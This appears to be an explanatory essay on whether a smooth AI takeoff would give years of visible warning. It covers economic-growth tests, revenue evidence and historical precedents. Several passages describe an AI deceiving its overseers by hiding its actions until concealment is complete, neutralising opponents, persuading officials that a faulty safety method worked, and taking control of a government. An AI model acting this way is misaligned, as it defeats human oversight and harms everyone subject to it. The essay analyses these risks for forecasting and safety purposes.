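# Whether a continuous AI takeoff means a gradual and visible end to AI's dependence on humans

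## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much warning the world would get before AI systems could take power from humans. AI systems today depend on people to make their chips, repair their data centers and supply their electricity. One camp expects this dependence to end slowly and in the open, if it ends at all, which would give governments and companies years to act. Critics answer that even if AI improves as steadily as this camp expects, humans could still lose control suddenly, or without anyone outside a few companies noticing.

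The optimists imagine, roughly, that AI will write most software, then do most bookkeeping, legal drafting and engineering design, and that some years later robots under AI direction will staff warehouses, building sites and mines. They expect each stage to last long enough to show up in hiring figures and become an election issue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* is the usual reference for this view, expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

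The critics imagine an economy that still looks ordinary, with growth of two or three per cent, most people in work, and robots still a novelty. Meanwhile, AI systems at a handful of companies do most of the research on their own successors, and one very expensive system has become indispensable to a political faction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, listed several such cases in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace clerks and drivers, but a single copy might be enough to control a government through its official leaders.

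AI capabilities could improve smoothly whether the resulting changes in the world look gradual or sudden. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, makes this point in a footnote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. If AI systems automated AI research before anything else, their cognitive abilities would rise quickly but smoothly for several years, while people outside the AI companies would see physical technology barely change until near the end of that period.

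### Takeoff: how smooth and how fast

Takeoff is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Writers measure it differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from when a system is roughly as capable as a human to when a system vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He called takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) lists this alongside about a dozen other definitions. One of them, from the researcher Tobias Baumann, measures how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity grows, without relying on the idea of a "human level".

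A continuous takeoff is one in which each AI system is only somewhat better than the last, roughly as past trends would predict. Barnett derived this definition by inverting a measure of jumps from the researcher Katja Grace, who sizes a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. If one new system delivers ten years of progress on the earlier trend, that is a ten-year jump. Whether a change counts as a jump can therefore depend on which trend is used. Technology advanced far faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have recorded the Industrial Revolution as a break, whereas one who fitted an accelerating curve to several thousand years of growth might not have.

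The word "slow" has also caused confusion. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. This definition concerns only the order of events, so a slow takeoff could happen soon or late. Christiano stressed that on his view AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his chief opponent in the debate, found this wording disingenuous, because people on Christiano's side usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present. They expect it sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

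Many readers took "slow" to mean "more years to prepare". Raemon (2024) objected in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff would, if anything, probably take less calendar time than a jumpy one, because people would start using AI to improve AI earlier. Christiano's test doesn't track smoothness exactly either. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve slowly and remain such a small part of the economy that output hardly responds until AI is nearly transformative. It is therefore clearer to use "continuous" for smoothness and "slow takeoff" for Christiano's test, and to give calendar time in years.

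Smoothness and calendar speed can combine in any of four ways:

- **Smooth and fast.** Tom Davidson's model of 2023, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes, had about three years between AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems followed within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre and still no place to ski.
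- **Smooth and slow.** The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in conversation with Cotra, expects robots to spread much as driverless taxis have, city by city and repair by repair. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026) he allows 10 to 20 years between a humanoid robot that works as well as a person and a world with hundreds of millions of affordable ones.
- **Jumpy and fast.** Yudkowsky's older scenario, which he nicknamed "foom", has a single system improve itself so quickly that it outruns the rest of the world's ability to control it.
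- **Jumpy and slow.** Powered flight is a historical model. The Wright brothers got from gliders to controlled aeroplanes in a few years, and it was decades before airliners carried ordinary travellers. The equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that finds a method far ahead of the trend but needs such scarce hardware that the method spreads over a generation.

### Takeover, and when it is too late to prevent it

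A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world's important decisions against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes takeover from extinction. It says that if misaligned AI took over, large fractions of humanity would probably die, but literal extinction seems unlikely. The distinction matters for arguments about dependence because, as Cotra observes, AI systems that killed every human before they could maintain their own machines would also destroy themselves. AI systems that ruled over living humans would not face that limit, or not in the same form.

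Bostrom also introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, for a lead large enough that one actor could achieve complete world domination if it tried. It is an extreme case of strategic position, which is what an actor can force or prevent given the strength and likely responses of others. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes it as the capability to take over the world, which an actor could have without using. The advantage is also relative to what others have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. For example, several countries can already destroy cities with nuclear weapons, but none of them can dictate to the rest.

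Writers have usually discussed decisive strategic advantage together with a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes superhuman and uncontrollable within a relatively short time. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, introduces it that way before separating the two. The smoothness and speed of a takeoff don't determine how evenly capability spreads between projects. The economist Robin Hanson thought the world economy might come to double within months but still expected no single project to outstrip the rest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the optimistic version of this view, in which many projects grow together, trade with and steal from one another, and form coalitions against whoever is slightly ahead.

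Finally, the point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that this is the date to plan around, and that it may fall years before any AI gives orders to anyone. In one of his cases, developers still have a very capable AI confined, but nobody knows how to align it, competitors are about to build their own, and there is no time left to talk them out of it. In another, AI systems are weak and narrow but so profitable that politicians cannot slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. In a third, tools for mass persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the loss of influence may be gradual and may already have begun.

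### Three senses of dependence on humans

AI systems depend on human thinking when people must do the research, design the systems, make the plans and diagnose faults. They depend on human physical labour when people must mine quartz, run chip factories, lay cables and replace broken pumps. They depend on human permission when they can operate only as long as the people who own the data centres, control the power supply and enforce the laws allow it.

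Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they, with their machines and industry, could maintain and multiply themselves after every human died. This definition covers AI's dependence on humans for thinking and manual work, but not for permission to operate. A fully robotic industry might be able to run without people and still shut down tomorrow because a court ordered it to. Permission also differs in kind from the other two. Engineers could in principle measure how much human thinking or manual work an AI system still needs, but whether people could withdraw their permission depends on who would obey them and what the AI could do to prevent it.

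The need for human thinking could end well before the need for human physical labour. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions without needing to understand the work. Lee, who is far more sceptical than Cotra, accepts that this would be theoretically possible a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he hopes the people would refuse. Cotra's forecasts in another issue of Planned Obsolescence follow the same order, with AI systems learning to carry on AI research alone before they learn to run what she calls AI production, which covers all the power plants, chip factories and factory equipment behind them.

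The order can be reversed in a single plant. A production line may run overnight with no workers present but still need engineers to design next year's product and work out why the yield has dropped.

AI could stop depending on human permission while it still depends on human labour. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could effectively take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The reverse is also possible. AI might become technically able to build and maintain power plants through robots while people go on doing that work. Because the AI would not have the robots it needed, the people at the plants would still control the electricity supply.

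"Ending" is a matter of degree. Cotra measures a sector's need for people by how far output would fall if they all stopped work. In farming it would fall by 100 per cent, as it would have in the year 1000, because a tractor still needs someone to drive or direct it. The need begins to decline when machines alone could produce something, however badly. It is gone when output would rise if the people left, which is roughly the situation in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down. The gap between these two thresholds could be many years or very few.

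### The optimistic argument in five steps

The case for expecting years of warning seldom appears in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

1. AI capability grows without jumps.
2. People put each level of capability to work across the economy before the next level arrives.
3. AI systems could take over only if they had become independent of human labour or already carried out a large share of production.
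4. AI's independence and its share of production therefore both grow over years, in public view.
5. People who see this happening can respond before the point of no return.

Step 1 is the claim that takeoff will be continuous, which by itself implies nothing about factories, governments or armies. Step 2 concerns how quickly AI is adopted. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* uses "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The optimist's argument requires such gaps to be short compared with the time between capability levels. If a new level arrived every year and businesses took five years to absorb each one, the visible economy would always reflect AI that was several generations old.

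Step 3 is about power rather than technology, since it implies that AI cannot gain control without either becoming independent of humans or taking on a large economic role. Step 4 treats the change as both gradual and visible, but a change may take years and still stay hidden inside company data centres or secret military programmes. Step 5 concerns the ability to act on a danger, which does not follow from seeing it. In Kokotajlo's case of the profitable but poorly controlled systems, everybody can see what is going on. The last two steps are common in policy writing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for instance, treats loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually and says that early detection makes timely intervention possible.

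The argument fails if any one of its five steps fails. Someone who thought each step 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the probability that all five hold at about 33 per cent. If the argument fails, it gives no reason to infer years of notice from smooth progress, but warning could still come some other way, for example from a takeover attempt that people defeat.

The two sides are also not cleanly divided over step 1. Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, put the chance of a fast one at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A critic can accept step 1 and reject everything after it. In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo assumes a takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and asks whether one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He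 later found an important flaw in one of his main arguments that it could, but the question arises even without a jump in what AI can do.

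## Why might AI run most of the economy before it could take over?

Engineers can usually build a poor version of a machine before they can build a good one, and people often pay for the poor version. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* applies this to AI. Before anyone builds an AI that could overpower the rest of the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal. Its owners will sell it and competitors will copy it, so the dangerous system will arrive in an economy that AI has already changed.

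The argument is strongest as a claim about money. Suppose a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, because the owner would have collected six months of enormous profits. Armies have the same incentive. If one system would let its owner dominate everyone, a cheaper and earlier system would have given its owner a large military advantage, which could have been used to seize the better one. A dangerous AI could appear in an otherwise ordinary economy only if every investor and government had passed up these gains.

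Widespread use of weaker AI would also make takeover harder. Christiano thought that even a crude early version of general AI would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. But by the time such an AI was built, other companies and armies would have systems nearly as good, unless one project had a long lead. An AI would then need to be stronger than that early version to take over.

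Christiano made the same argument about self-improvement, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. In an exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed an AI that doubles the speed of AI research. Christiano thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This growth is explosive, but it starts slowly enough for people to follow. He expected AI to be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them, and then to take something like a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

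He considered the historical record of this kind of reasoning very good, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

### The four-year test against history

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate. The four-year doubling in Christiano's test would require growth of about 19 per cent a year. He expected world growth to reach around 50 per cent a year before it reached 100 per cent, and thought the two would probably be years apart. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

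AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of gross world product for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times that number. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the start of farming around 9000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, although the records are sparse.

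The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, which helps Christiano's case because it is the change people most often compare with AI. But the spread of farming may well be on the list, and Christiano himself has likened a takeoff that fails his test to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. Two neighbouring cases from sparse prehistoric data are weak evidence, but they make it hard to say that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented.

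### A model with two kinds of output

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raised the more serious difficulty for the test, which is that steadily improving AI may add too little to change output noticeably until just before the end. Christiano replied with a simple model, which he once calls a "perfect complements" model, apparently meaning "substitutes".

Hold the output of human workers fixed at 1. Let AI output be *a*, and let it multiply by *g* every year. The two are perfect substitutes, so a unit of AI work is worth exactly as much as a unit of human work and total output is 1 + *a*. A year later the total will be 1 + *ga*. The first one-year doubling therefore begins when

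1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

When the explosive year begins, AI's share of the economy is *a*/(1 + *a*), which simplifies to 1/(*g* − 1). The faster AI output grows, the smaller this share is.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output (*g*) | AI's share when the first one-year doubling begins | Years to get there from a 1% share | Growth of total output over the four years before |
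|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 5.8 | 2.85 times |
| 3 | 50% | 4.2 | 1.98 times |
| 5 | 25% | 2.2 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1 | 1.12 times |

The row for *g* = 3 is the boundary. Starting four years before the explosive year, AI output runs 1/81, 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1. Total output runs 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2.00, then reaches 4.00 a year later. Over the four years it multiplies by 1.98, just short of doubling. Christiano added that human output would also be growing. If it grows by 3 per cent a year, total output more than doubles over the four years, multiplying by about 2.2, and the boundary rises to a *g* of about 3.2.

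In this model, a slow takeoff is impossible above the boundary. The economy starts at about the size of human output, so it can't double until AI output matches human output. If AI output is growing fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is still a third of human output.

The yearly growth rates give a better idea of what people would live through. At *g* = 3, total output grows by about 2 per cent, then 7, 20, 50 and 100 per cent in successive years. A government would see at least two years of clearly abnormal growth before the doubling year. At *g* = 10, output grows by 1 per cent, then 11, then 100. There is only one abnormal year before the doubling year, and people still produce eight ninths of everything when the doubling begins. In both cases, AI produces more than half of output by the end of the doubling year. So AI runs most of the economy at some point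 even in the fast case, but there is perhaps only a year between AI looking like one more growing industry and AI outproducing humanity.

AI improves smoothly in every row of the table because *g* is constant. The model gives AI's share when growth explodes, but it doesn't include a takeover, so we can conclude that AI could not seize power before then only if we assume that power depends on output.

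### What would slow the process or speed it up

Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year, so his model, taken literally, predicted a fast takeoff. He gave several reasons why the real takeoff would be slower.

The most important reason is that humans and AI are partly complements, meaning that together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. An AI that can do an hour's programming but can't run a month-long project is worth much more to a company with someone who can split the project into hour-long tasks. Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance that this limit on task length would be enough on its own to make takeoff unambiguously slow.

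The formula (1 + √*a*)² is a standard way to represent inputs that help each other. If it replaces the simple sum in the model, total output is 1.21 instead of 1.01 when AI output is only 0.01, because even a little AI adds a lot when there is plenty of human work to combine it with. If AI output grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when the total is about 2.26, up from 1.04 four years earlier. The total more than doubles over those four years, which passes the test, whereas the plain sum at the same *g* fell far short. The boundary moves from a *g* of 3 to about 5.6. This formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured which formula would describe the final years before very powerful AI.

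One commenter on the same post thought complementarity was low enough in practice for forecasters to ignore. The commenter cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that if you speed up one part of a process, the other parts soon take nearly all the time. On that view, when AI does nine tenths of a job, the last tenth still limits the speed, and most of the gain comes when people leave the process altogether. The commenter said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this, so here, at least, both sides agree that they are arguing about complementarity.

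Christiano also expected the need for capital to slow AI progress. AI research needs new computers and large experimental training runs as well as researchers, so doubling the supply of researchers does not double the results. Many researchers working at once also duplicate each other's work. Part of AI's rapid growth has come from rapid growth in investment, which is harder to sustain once companies are spending hundreds of billions.

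Other considerations point to a faster takeoff. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but nearly all AI systems could. If half of AI output went back into AI research, progress would start to accelerate when AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. The value of extra AI could also rise abruptly. Adding copies of a weak system brings in very little today, but adding copies of one that can replace a skilled worker should be at least as valuable as adding workers. In the model, *g* would then rise in the last years, which are the ones the four-year test depends on.

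Taking all this together, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff on his test from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. He put almost all of it on worlds close to the boundary, and less than 10 per cent on far more abrupt scenarios that he and others called "teleportation". The increase changes his overall view less than it might seem, because a world that narrowly fails the test looks much like one that narrowly passes. Still, he thought the prediction in his essay had little better than an even chance of coming true.

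He added that the answer may depend on how AI research is valued. If AI systems spend most of their effort on AI research, total output depends on what that research is worth, and some reasonable valuations would imply a fast takeoff while others would imply a slow one. He thought slow takeoff was a fairly safe prediction if the valuations came from "alien accountants" who could see the research's full future value. That may be correct as economics, but a government would not have those valuations.

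### What the revenues of AI companies imply

Christiano thought the biggest open question was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. If its revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, much would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

In 2023 he used this to argue that the evidence already favoured his side. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they earn less, but nobody says how much less, so he spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million (a team of ten) to $10 trillion. That range covers six factors of ten, so each gets a sixth of the probability. He guessed that revenue for 2023 was about $1 billion, which is two factors of ten above the bottom. If the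 fast view were right, there was therefore a one-third chance that takeoff would already have happened. Since it hadn't, the odds of slow takeoff should rise by a factor of 3/2. If revenue reached $100 billion a year without a takeoff, the total factor would be 3, and someone who began at even odds would put slow takeoff at 75 per cent.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks fast takeoff is more likely, objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for him. Byrnes thinks today's language models are not an early form of the AI that will matter, so a belief about how quickly that later AI will take off implies nothing about how much revenue language models bring in. Similarly, he said, the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays, and it would be absurd to attribute an evenly spread guess about tritium to physicists and then mark them down when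 the guess failed. He also thought the early part of the revenue range carried no information. Translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and people had known for decades that software could take some of it, so no sensible person would have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion.

Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must still expect the impact of ordinary AI to level off somewhere, because if ordinary AI transformed the world before Byrnes's kind of AI arrived, that would be a slow takeoff. Byrnes suggested a level comparable to the impact of the internet or the car. Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion.

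Byrnes seems right that the even spread represents nobody's actual beliefs, and Christiano seems right that the fast view becomes less plausible as AI revenue rises. But if Byrnes's ceiling is around the size of the internet industry, nearly all of the evidence against the fast view would come only after AI revenue passed $1 trillion a year, which AI companies have not reached.

They have got a good deal further than in 2023. Companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, whom Sherwood News (2026) cited in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. The figures for 2026 are less certain:

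- **OpenAI, August:** more than $40 billion, as The Business Times (August 2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*.
- **OpenAI, late September:** nearly $70 billion. This is unconfirmed. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters.
- **Anthropic, end of July:** more than $65 billion. This is also unconfirmed. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, cited one source.

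If the unconfirmed figures are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year. That exceeds Christiano's $100 billion mark and, by his calculation, multiplies the odds of slow takeoff by a little over 3.

The growth rates suggest the opposite. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If it stood at $20 billion at the end of 2025, the August figure of $40 billion implies growth of about 3 times a year, and the September figure of $70 billion implies about 5 times. Such a large rise in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic has grown even faster. *“It surprised us”* (Clubic, May 2026) reported its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a pace equivalent to 80 times a year, or a tripling in three months. The company had planned for growth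 of ten times a year.

In the model, these are values of *g* at or above the boundary. The size of AI revenue supports Christiano's picture of an industry that becomes very large before the end, but its fast growth makes the world less likely to pass his test. If we take world output as $100 trillion and treat the $135 billion as all of AI's output, the first one-year doubling would begin in about six years at *g* = 3, a little under three and a half years at *g* = 5, and about two years at *g* = 10.

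Those dates are unreliable because revenue is a poor measure of output. Competition can lower the price of AI work while the amount of work grows, customers may gain far more than they pay, and one company's growth may come partly from taking a rival's sales. Christiano himself suggested that costs might be a more reliable measure. Such growth also tends to slow as an industry gets bigger.

Much depends on when very powerful AI arrives. At a tripling every year, $135 billion becomes about $3.6 trillion after three years, $11 trillion after four and $33 trillion after five. That leaves ample time to reach the tens of trillions that Christiano described if very powerful AI is ten years off, but not if it is three years off. Kokotajlo made this point about Christiano's test several years ago, noting that for human-level AI to arrive in 2030 after a slow takeoff, the world economy would have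 to double between 2025 and 2028. Christiano has said that he finds slow takeoff easy to picture largely because he expects transformative AI in the 2030s rather than the 2020s.

### Could growth stay ordinary until the end?

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that AI would run most of the economy before it could take over. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. He expected impressive advances in AI before then, but thought most of them would have little effect on the economy.

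One reason was regulation. In 2021, designing a vaccine already took about a day, but getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed vaccines in an hour would hardly change how many people got vaccinated. He thought the same held for houses, aircraft and medical devices. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when an AI using the same technology ended the world, since that AI would not seek approval.

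Christiano replied that people could build more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, and power lines. He expected some countries to forbid this but thought it improbable that all would. He also argued that if an AI able to end the world could appear suddenly, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too, and they don't. After more discussion, he saw why Yudkowsky didn't have to expect such products. Yudkowsky's view is that bureaucracy keeps good products off the market but wouldn't stop a takeover.

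AI sales since 2021 show that AI can find very large markets despite regulators, but they are only partial evidence on this question. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would bet on a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants, and coding assistants and chatbots are much of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. It is still unclear whether AI could double the output of the construction industry.

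Yudkowsky also objected that a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. He thought self-improvement would work like this, and he applied the same reasoning to deception. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has good reason to act. The second AI may be only slightly better than the first, but because the first waits, people would see no smaller attempt to learn from before the second acts.

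Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but the same rate of progress transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Christiano accepted that feedback loops can be explosive, but argued that an earlier system would have taken off first. If the final AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system built years before could have done it in a month. This is a good reply where a worse AI does the same thing more slowly. It is weaker against the case of deception, because an AI that is 95 per cent concealed waits rather than taking over the world slowly.

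Yudkowsky and Christiano argued at length about chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains but who have far less than a third of our technology. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest improvement in a brain can open up nearly every skill at once, and he pointed out that there is no half-human species with a tenth of our impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it could have left large gains in those skills unused, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and would pick up such gains early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years before hiring a sales department. Sales would then shoot up, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious.

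Yudkowsky replied that inventors constantly overlook things. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with a tiny share of what the world was spending on transport, and a small team at the AI company DeepMind built the Go-playing program AlphaGo while other firms spent billions on other software. He argued that even if a trillion dollars went into AI, the dangerous system might come from a fringe project that nobody else had thought worth funding. Christiano answered that AlphaGo jumped ahead of earlier programs because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He did not expect this to happen again in a field where everyone was already spending heavily, though he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

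Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet. Christiano offered to bet that gross world product would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. But nobody could declare Yudkowsky the winner until the world had ended, because the growth could still happen before then.

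## Would economic statistics show the change in time?

If people put each generation of AI to work before the next one arrives, as step 2 of the optimistic argument claims, a government could track the approach of dangerous AI in its growth figures. Kokotajlo argued against relying on this in a 2020 essay on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. He thought there was a good chance that the point of no return would come years before growth in world GDP sped up.

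Some AI abilities would make the economy grow faster, but only once companies had designed products, built factories and found customers. The abilities that would take the world past the point of no return would also take time to have that effect. Kokotajlo saw no reason to assume that the same abilities would cause both events, or that the two delays would be equally long, so he thought anyone who expected the events to coincide had to explain why. He accepted that faster growth might come first, possibly by years.

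Kokotajlo also gave reasons to think a takeover might take less time than speeding up the whole economy, which requires AI to compete with established firms in one industry after another. An AI that wants to escape human control only has to neutralise the people who would stop it, and in 2020 he described them as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, the AI would only need to persuade officials that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already. Growth might also stay ordinary because rival superpowers kept their best AI research off the market.

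Kokotajlo illustrated the mismatch with two scenarios. In the first, businesses take several years to bring new technology into wide use, but a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. People are already alarmed because weaker systems have made fortunes and caused accidents, yet the point of no return still passes while growth is ordinary. Growth later jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, without a period at 30 per cent in between. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Shortages of computers and leftover restrictions then hold the AI back, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year.

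The first of these takeoffs would count as fast under Christiano's test and the second as slow, although people had far more warning in the first. The scenarios show only that the test can mislead. How often it would mislead depends on the two delays, and there is some historical evidence on both.

### European expansion and world output

By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and coastal forts dominated the oceans. By the estimates Kokotajlo used, world output was still growing at roughly the pace it had kept since antiquity, and growth did not speed up much until around 1850. He concluded that the point of no return for everyone else had passed before the growth figures rose. Christiano compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and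 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

A commenter on the essay answered that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, especially in the countries doing the conquering. The commenter measured growth by population, which is a fair proxy for output before industrialization. Britain's population grew 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 per cent between 1700 and 1820. Even the lowest of these rates was fast by ancient standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold.

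Kokotajlo replied with estimates that world output grew by 0.47 per cent a year around 1350 and by 0.40 per cent around 1700. The growth around 1350 probably reflects recovery from disasters, but someone looking at the 1700 figure could have explained it away the same way. In the modern version the two of them worked out, US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. Kokotajlo thought that five years into the second doubling, respectable economists might still be calling the growth a recovery from some crisis. But he conceded that the precedent was weaker support than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

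He had already warned in his essay against relying on such analogies. He could find no clear historical equivalent of a misaligned AI, and he wondered whether the internet was the modern counterpart of the sailing ship, which would mean the early stage had already happened.

The precedent seems weak evidence that growth comes too late, but better evidence that people can misread it as it happens. Historians can see the acceleration before 1700 because they have figures for the right countries and know what happened next. Governments now get new figures every quarter, but they would get only eight sets during a two-year takeoff.

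### Adoption takes time

Technologies that change many industries at once have often been slow to raise output. In *The Economics of Growth*, a summary of the research, the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt give steam engines, electric dynamos, lasers and computers as examples of these general-purpose technologies. Firms had to reorganise at considerable cost to use each of them, so a major invention may at first lower output, productivity and employment.

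Factory owners who bought electric motors often began by replacing the steam engine with one and keeping the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came decades later, when builders laid out factories around a separate motor for each machine. Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a mismatch economists came to call the productivity paradox.

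Christiano didn't think AI would repeat this pattern. Looking back on his essay later, Kokotajlo reported a conversation in which Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. A company could therefore deploy an AI system, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before a substantially better version existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind.

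Christiano's reply is convincing for software. A company can offer a new model to millions of customers as soon as it is ready, and AI companies' revenues have grown far faster than those of most earlier industries. But customers still have to change how their employees work. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of takeoff the first section described, pointed out that it is hard to automate a fifth of a job. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and employers have arranged them around one person who knows the whole context. Firms normally solve this problem by redesigning the work, which typically takes decades.

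If AI that can do all of a job arrives only a few years after AI that can do part of it, many firms won't have finished redesigning the work by then. They might sensibly wait for a system that can replace the whole worker without a redesign. Step 2 would then fail even though AI had improved smoothly, because most of the economy would have skipped the intermediate levels.

### Work that never reaches the market

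An AI company with a very capable system can sell access to it or use it to build a better one. Davidson thought a company that could automate its own research might prefer building, and that regulation would hinder this less than most other uses. The company might start selling seriously only after the gains from self-improvement had run out, and the economy could then change extremely fast. He still expected companies to sell something before then, since they need money and investors.

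National accounts include research that a company carries out for itself, but statisticians generally value it at what it cost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a case where that cost was small. The company gave a group of AI agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored the answers by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

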